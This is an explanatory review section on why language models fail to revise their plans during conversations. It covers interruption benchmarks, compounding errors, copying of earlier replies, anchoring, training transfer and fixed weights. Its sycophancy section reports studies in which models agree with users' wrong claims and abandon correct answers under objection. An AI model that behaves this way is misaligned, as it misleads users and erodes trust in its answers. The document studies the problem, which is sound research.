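The figures below are from Thinking Machines Lab, which has a stake in the comparison. The second column covers interruptions, brief acknowledgements, speech addressed to someone else and background speech, and the third covers how well the model follows and remembers instructions.

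| Model | Delay before replying | Overlapping speech (score) | Instructions in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 s | 77.8 | 43.4% |
| GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | 1.18 s | 46.8 | 37.6% |
| GPT-realtime-2.0, most reasoning | 1.63 s | 47.8 | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 s | 54.3 | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 s | 45.5 | 36.1% |

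The new system replies fastest and handles overlapping speech best, but GPT-realtime-2.0 follows instructions better when it has time to reason. None of these results shows what happens if the user changes the task while the background model is reasoning. The two models share their context, but the background model may have trouble with a late update, as Wu and colleagues' models did.

*Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) brings new input into a model's reasoning without retraining the model. Three streams of text grow side by side, one each for the user's input, the model's private thoughts and its public reply. The reply can begin while the model is still thinking, and it pauses when it has to wait for the next thought. In the researchers' tests, the first token arrived up to 80 times sooner, and the model kept the gains in accuracy from reasoning. These speed measurements don't show how well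 the model revises its reasoning when the user adds something.

*EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voice models correctly change what they are saying after an interruption. Sometimes a model acknowledged the new information but didn't use it, for example by recommending a drink with caffeine after the user had ruled out caffeine. At other times it forgot an earlier requirement, or answered the interruption and never finished the original task. No model passed more than half of the tests. These results probably overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers took exchanges that one model had failed and replayed them to the others.

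The study's comparison with uninterrupted conversations is more informative. Across 48 conversations, models failed 92 times when interrupted and 55 times when they received the same content in separate turns. If the researchers chose these conversations because a model had already failed in them, some of the difference could be due to chance. The study doesn't cover OpenAI's current voice model, GPT-Live, which came out three months later.

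## What causes these failures

A model may keep booking from London after the user has mentioned Leeds because its training seldom rewarded revision, or because its own earlier text makes it more likely to continue with the original plan. Researchers have also suggested that preference training rewards agreement, that a system can't adapt properly if its weights never change during use, and that turn-based conversation doesn't allow interruption. Several of these causes may act at once, so a good experiment removes one and leaves the others in place. It also has to rule out the possibility that models do worse on tests in which something changes because those tests may simply be longer and harder.

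### Longer and harder tests

Any model that makes occasional mistakes will fail more often on longer tasks, even if nothing changes along the way. Suppose it gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects an error. It then completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* derives the number of steps at which its chance of success has fallen to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

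If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting every step right falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes about 693 steps. A model could therefore do badly in long conversations without being rigid.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-122B did much better when the user only confirmed the request than when the user changed it, in equally long conversations. The models Laban and colleagues tested performed only slightly worse when all the pieces of a request came in one message, so the fragmented wording wasn't the main problem.

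Models may also fail because the altered tasks are harder, and testing this requires a different control. In AGNI's altered tasks, telling the model about the change left the environment as it was but recovered most of the lost successes on one collection, so difficulty doesn't explain most of the losses there. The remaining losses may well be due to difficulty. Conversation length can't be ruled out in every case, because in Zhang and colleagues' school maths problems, long conversations without changes hurt performance as much as those with them.

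### The model's own earlier text

A model's context includes its own earlier replies, and pretraining taught it to continue texts the way they began. A text with several wrong sums probably contains another, so a model that has made mistakes may go on to make more. If this causes the failures, adding mistakes to the earlier replies without changing their length should lower later accuracy, and removing the replies should raise it.

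*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* used a task that needs no planning to test the effect of mistakes. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

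The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with totals, a chosen share of which were wrong. They counted a new answer as right if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, so an inherited mistake didn't count twice. When all the earlier totals were correct, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the length of the history. Models with over 200 billion weights had almost no such loss, but even they did worse at turn 100 as the share of wrong totals rose.

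Reasoning did fix this problem in Qwen3 models, which performed equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had made the models less inclined to continue a pattern. Alternatively, the models may have ignored their earlier answers, since their reasoning never mentioned them. That would explain why the fix doesn't carry over to ordinary conversations, where a model often needs its earlier replies. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models when a request arrived in pieces.

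Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, instead replaced each earlier reply with a short placeholder while giving models 103 maths problems in pieces. Accuracy partly recovered. The models now solved some problems where a detail invented in an early reply had previously led to a wrong answer.

They also had GPT-5 compare replies written with and without the full history of 350 real conversations. For most of the four models, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked at least as well as keeping the full text. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. A model's earlier replies therefore contain information that improves later replies, as well as mistakes that the model may copy.

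In one conversation, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, then asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting that suited only UMAP, which introduced a bug. A model judge found carry-over of this general kind in 14% of GPT-5.2's replies. Huang and colleagues retested 96 of these cases with the earlier replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length, and the carry-over disappeared in all of them.

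The filler test answers the objection that any long context would have caused these errors. But the result was partly guaranteed, because a model can't carry over a setting from a reply that has been removed. The researchers also retested only replies that the judge had already flagged, and some of those errors might have disappeared on a second attempt even with the original history. The test is therefore better evidence of where the errors came from than of how much a user would gain by removing the replies.

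Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied a simple case in which an agent makes one tool call and reads that it failed. He tested six models with at most 1.7 billion weights. Given four possible calls, the models assigned the failed one a probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 afterwards. When he replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, the probability of repeating the call still rose, and this accounted for 83% of the effect. Most of the increase therefore came from having the call's wording in the context, regardless of the message that followed.

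Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context in which the model had chosen that call. The copying effect was weaker in the larger of these models, so it may contribute little to failures in a current flagship. It could be one reason Grok 4.20 so often repeated failed commands in AGNI, but nobody has tested that.

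Earlier text can also influence an answer when the model didn't write it. Psychologists call the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate anchoring. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025), eleven models had to estimate, for example, how many fjords Norway has, after first saying whether the number was higher or lower than 2,500. The researchers asked each question 100 times with a high number and 100 times with a low one, and compared the median answers $M$ with the anchors $a$:

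$$A = \left|\frac{M_{\text{high}} - M_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

If anchors of 500 and 2,500 lead to median answers of 900 and 1,700, the index is the difference between the answers divided by the difference between the anchors, or 800/2,000 = 0.4. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. Other questions came after an irrelevant number, as when a slot machine stopped on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. Across both types of question, the researchers found clear anchoring on 22% of questions for Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 25% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 61% for the smallest model.

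The researchers looked for the mechanism with causal tracing, which copies internal numbers from one run of the model into another to see which ones change the answer. The tokens related to the anchor mattered less than expected, and they had their influence mainly in the network's early layers. The researchers therefore describe anchoring as shallow, which fits the finding that reasoning reduced it more than any other remedy. The anchoring that remains in reasoning models may also be partly sensible, because a number in a question, such as 2,500 fjords, can suggest the right order of magnitude. Irrelevant numbers, such as one from a slot machine, clearly swayed Qwen3 on only 5% of questions.

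A number in a user's message can anchor a model's answer. Kumaran and colleagues found a different effect, in which a model became more confident after seeing its own first answer. Both effects show that earlier text can affect an answer without adding evidence, but they can't explain why a model gets an altered puzzle wrong in its first reply.

### Training that seldom rewards revision

Deleting a failed tool call from the context doesn't change the weights that produced it. Those weights come from training mostly on examples in which nobody had to change course. Pretraining text usually shows finished work, ordinary example replies used for fine-tuning contain few corrections, and training environments tend to behave as expected. If this is the cause, training a model to change course should help, even with kinds of change it didn't see in training.

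The evidence is mixed. Training on altered tasks made Qwen3-8B much better at AGNI's other altered tasks, but it hardly helped on TB-Lite, a collection of tasks not used in training. BeliefTrack's training carried over better, since practice with rules about numbers also made a model better at revising its diagnosis of a faulty circuit.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows how a model can learn a good method and then drop it when the task changes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to run functions backwards. The model sees a function's code and an output, and has to find several inputs that produce it. For example, a simple function might replace each digit with its remainder after division by 5, so 738 becomes 233. To find inputs for 233, the model could work out that the first digit must be 2 or 7 and each of the others 3 or 8, which the researchers call derivation.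 It could also try 000, 001, 002 and so on, which they call enumeration.

Deriving the answer is far more efficient than guessing. Knowing that the first digit is 2 or 7 rules out 800 of the 1,000 possible inputs, while a wrong guess rules out only one. Although the training rewarded only correct answers, the model learned to derive them. On new functions of the same difficulty, it used derivation 85% of the time and answered correctly about 90% of the time.

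Pang and Wang then made the outputs longer, asked for more answers or used functions that change the length of the number. On these three harder sets of tasks, the model derived fewer than half of its answers. On functions that change the length, accuracy fell to 6%. In most failures, the model tried one number after another until it reached the token limit. It had used derivation, a better method, on almost the same task, but it went back to guessing where guessing was least likely to work.

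Adding a different kind of task to the training largely restored derivation. In these tasks, each output of a function had only one possible input, so a model could work backwards with more certainty. The added tasks were no harder than the original ones by the researchers' measures, and they were less like the final test. Even so, derivation became almost twice as common on the difficult sets, and accuracy rose.

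This finding supports the view that training tasks determine which methods a model keeps using in unfamiliar conditions. It is weaker evidence about revision, because the extra tasks didn't reward changing course either. The evidence also comes mainly from one small model on an artificial task, and a model judge counted every answer that wasn't pure enumeration as derivation.

The main problem with blaming training is that it could explain any result, since training shapes nearly everything a model does. The explanation is testable only if it predicts which kinds of practice will help. The simplest version predicts that any practice with changes will make a model generally adaptable. AGNI's training on altered tasks transferred poorly to TB-Lite, which is evidence against that version.

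### Preference training that rewards agreement

Preference training may cause sycophancy. People who compare replies may prefer the one that agrees with them, and training on those preferences would teach the model to agree whether or not the user is right. If so, sycophancy should be low before preference training and rise during it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early study of why models agree with users. The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then estimated how each feature affected which reply people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6%. In 95% of cases, the scoring model used to train Claude 2 also favoured a convincing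 reply that confirmed a user's misconception over a correction without an explanation. When the correction included an explanation, the scoring model usually chose it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false reply 45% of the time.

But training against that scoring model increased only some forms of sycophancy, and the chat model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and example replies probably contributed too.

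Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined the human choices and separated justified agreement from unjustified. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 and 1.5 points in two other collections. Preferred replies were often more agreeable because the user was right. Where users made wrong moral claims, voters on an open website favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while paid annotators from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable one. What models learn from preference training therefore depends on who chooses the preferred replies.

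The strongest objection comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which measured three open models of 3 to 8 billion weights after each stage. The table shows the results of two of its three tests, in per cent. The first measures how often the model agrees with an opinion the user states, and the second measures how often it gives up correct answers when the user disputes them.

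| Test | Model | After pretraining | After example replies | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Gives up right answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

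Most of the sycophancy in these models can't have begun in preference training. Across all three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise late in training came after it, in a stage that rewards checkable answers, when OLMo 3's sycophancy on opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that the share of changed answers mixes up two things: how much a suggestion moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. They measure the push of a suggestion $s$ as the fall in the model's preference for its own answer $a$ over the suggested answer $x$:

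$$\text{push} = \ln\frac{p(a)}{p(x)} - \ln\frac{p(a \mid s)}{p(x \mid s)}$$

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, and the suggestion changes these to 50% and 40%. The push, measured in log-odds, is 2.08 − 0.22 = 1.86, and the model keeps its answer. Another model that starts at 50% and 30% would switch after the same push. Counting changed answers would make the second model look more sycophantic, although the suggestion moved both equally.

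A study of 13 versions of open models found two behaviours with different origins. Models fresh from pretraining already followed claims in a question, and a professor's claim influenced their answers more than one from an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept their answers when a user objected, while every version with later training gave in more often. For some of those versions, the later training consisted only of example replies, so preference training wasn't necessary for this behaviour either.

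This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose models gave up right answers most often after pretraining. But the user in Yang's tests escalated to arguments and citations, while the user in Yao's only objected or named another answer. It is also hard to test a model in conversation before it has learned to hold one, so both results are uncertain.

Preference training may still strengthen a tendency that it didn't create. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how this can happen and proposes a change to training meant to prevent it. Yao and colleagues also cite a study in which models' tendency to give way to objections grew mainly during preference training. Human preferences could also enter through the example replies, if models that had already been through preference training wrote them. But agreement can also increase without any change to a model's weights.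 Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised unjustified agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

### Weights that don't change during use

Whatever a chat model learns from a user exists only in its context. On one view, the model can therefore respond to new information but can't acquire a new skill or lose an old habit, because that would require changing its weights. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that an intelligent system has to keep learning from its own experience. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that learning within a long context may be enough for much work.

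Fixed weights don't appear to prevent adaptation altogether. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to learn the rules of games without being told them, is strong evidence that a model can adapt, even if some of the games resembled its training data. So is the rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's score when the surrounding program kept more of its reasoning, because only the context changed.

Training made the models in AGNI and Intent-OPSD better at adapting, but training ended before the test and their weights stayed fixed during it. These results therefore don't support the case for changing weights during use.

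A weaker version of Sutton's argument still holds. Knowledge in a model's weights can interfere with how it uses what it reads. Zhang and Li's agents, for example, followed reversed data much more often when meaningless codes replaced the gene names. A user who corrects a model every day for a month also has to rely on saved notes, which may preserve facts better than skills. But learning in the weights is risky too, because a model that trained itself on every conversation could repeat errors from a mislabelled dataset or a user's false claim in later answers.

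A fair test would give two copies of a model the same month of work, one as notes and the other as further training. Researchers would then test both copies with a changed tool and a set of old tasks, to see which adapts better and what each has forgotten. Until someone runs this test, the evidence favours Amodei's side for changes within one conversation but doesn't settle how much a model can learn over months.

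### Conversation by turns

If models failed to revise because they can't receive corrections while writing, they should revise well when a correction arrives between turns, and even better when they can receive one mid-response.

Most of the evidence goes against both predictions. The models that mishandled a changed request or kept an early guess had received the new message normally, before they began their next reply. The closest comparison is EchoChain, where voice models failed more often when interrupted than when they received the same content in separate turns. Wu and colleagues likewise found that ending a reasoning run and sending the update as a normal message worked better than inserting it into the run.

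Chat models may struggle with messages that arrive mid-reply because they learned almost entirely from turn-based conversations, where such messages don't occur. A model trained from the start to listen while it generates might do better. Thinking Machines Lab's results show that such a model can handle overlapping speech well, but not that it can change its plan during a long piece of reasoning. For now, the turn-based format explains why a correction arrives late and why the model wastes work in the meantime, but not why the model fails to use the correction afterwards.

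### Which cause fits which failure

The table sets each cause against the failures to which the evidence ties it and those that it leaves unexplained.

| Proposed cause | What it can explain | What it can't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and harder tests | Part of the loss in long conversations and on tasks with altered tools | Losses that remain when only the change is removed; giving up a right answer after one objection |
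| The model's own earlier text | Early guesses that persist; repeated tool calls in small models; errors that lead to more errors | The usual answer to an altered puzzle in a first reply; giving up a right answer that is already in the context |
| Training that seldom rewards revision | Poor recovery from changed tools; good methods dropped on harder tasks; confusion over updates during reasoning | Why some training on changes carries over to new tasks and some hardly does |
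| Preference training that rewards agreement | Some of the movement towards a user's opinion or objection | Agreement that exists before preference training; repeated tool calls; ignoring reversed data |
| Weights that don't change during use | Lessons lost between conversations; outdated knowledge of a tool | Failures within one conversation when the context contains everything needed |
| Conversation by turns | Late corrections and wasted work | Failures after the correction has arrived |
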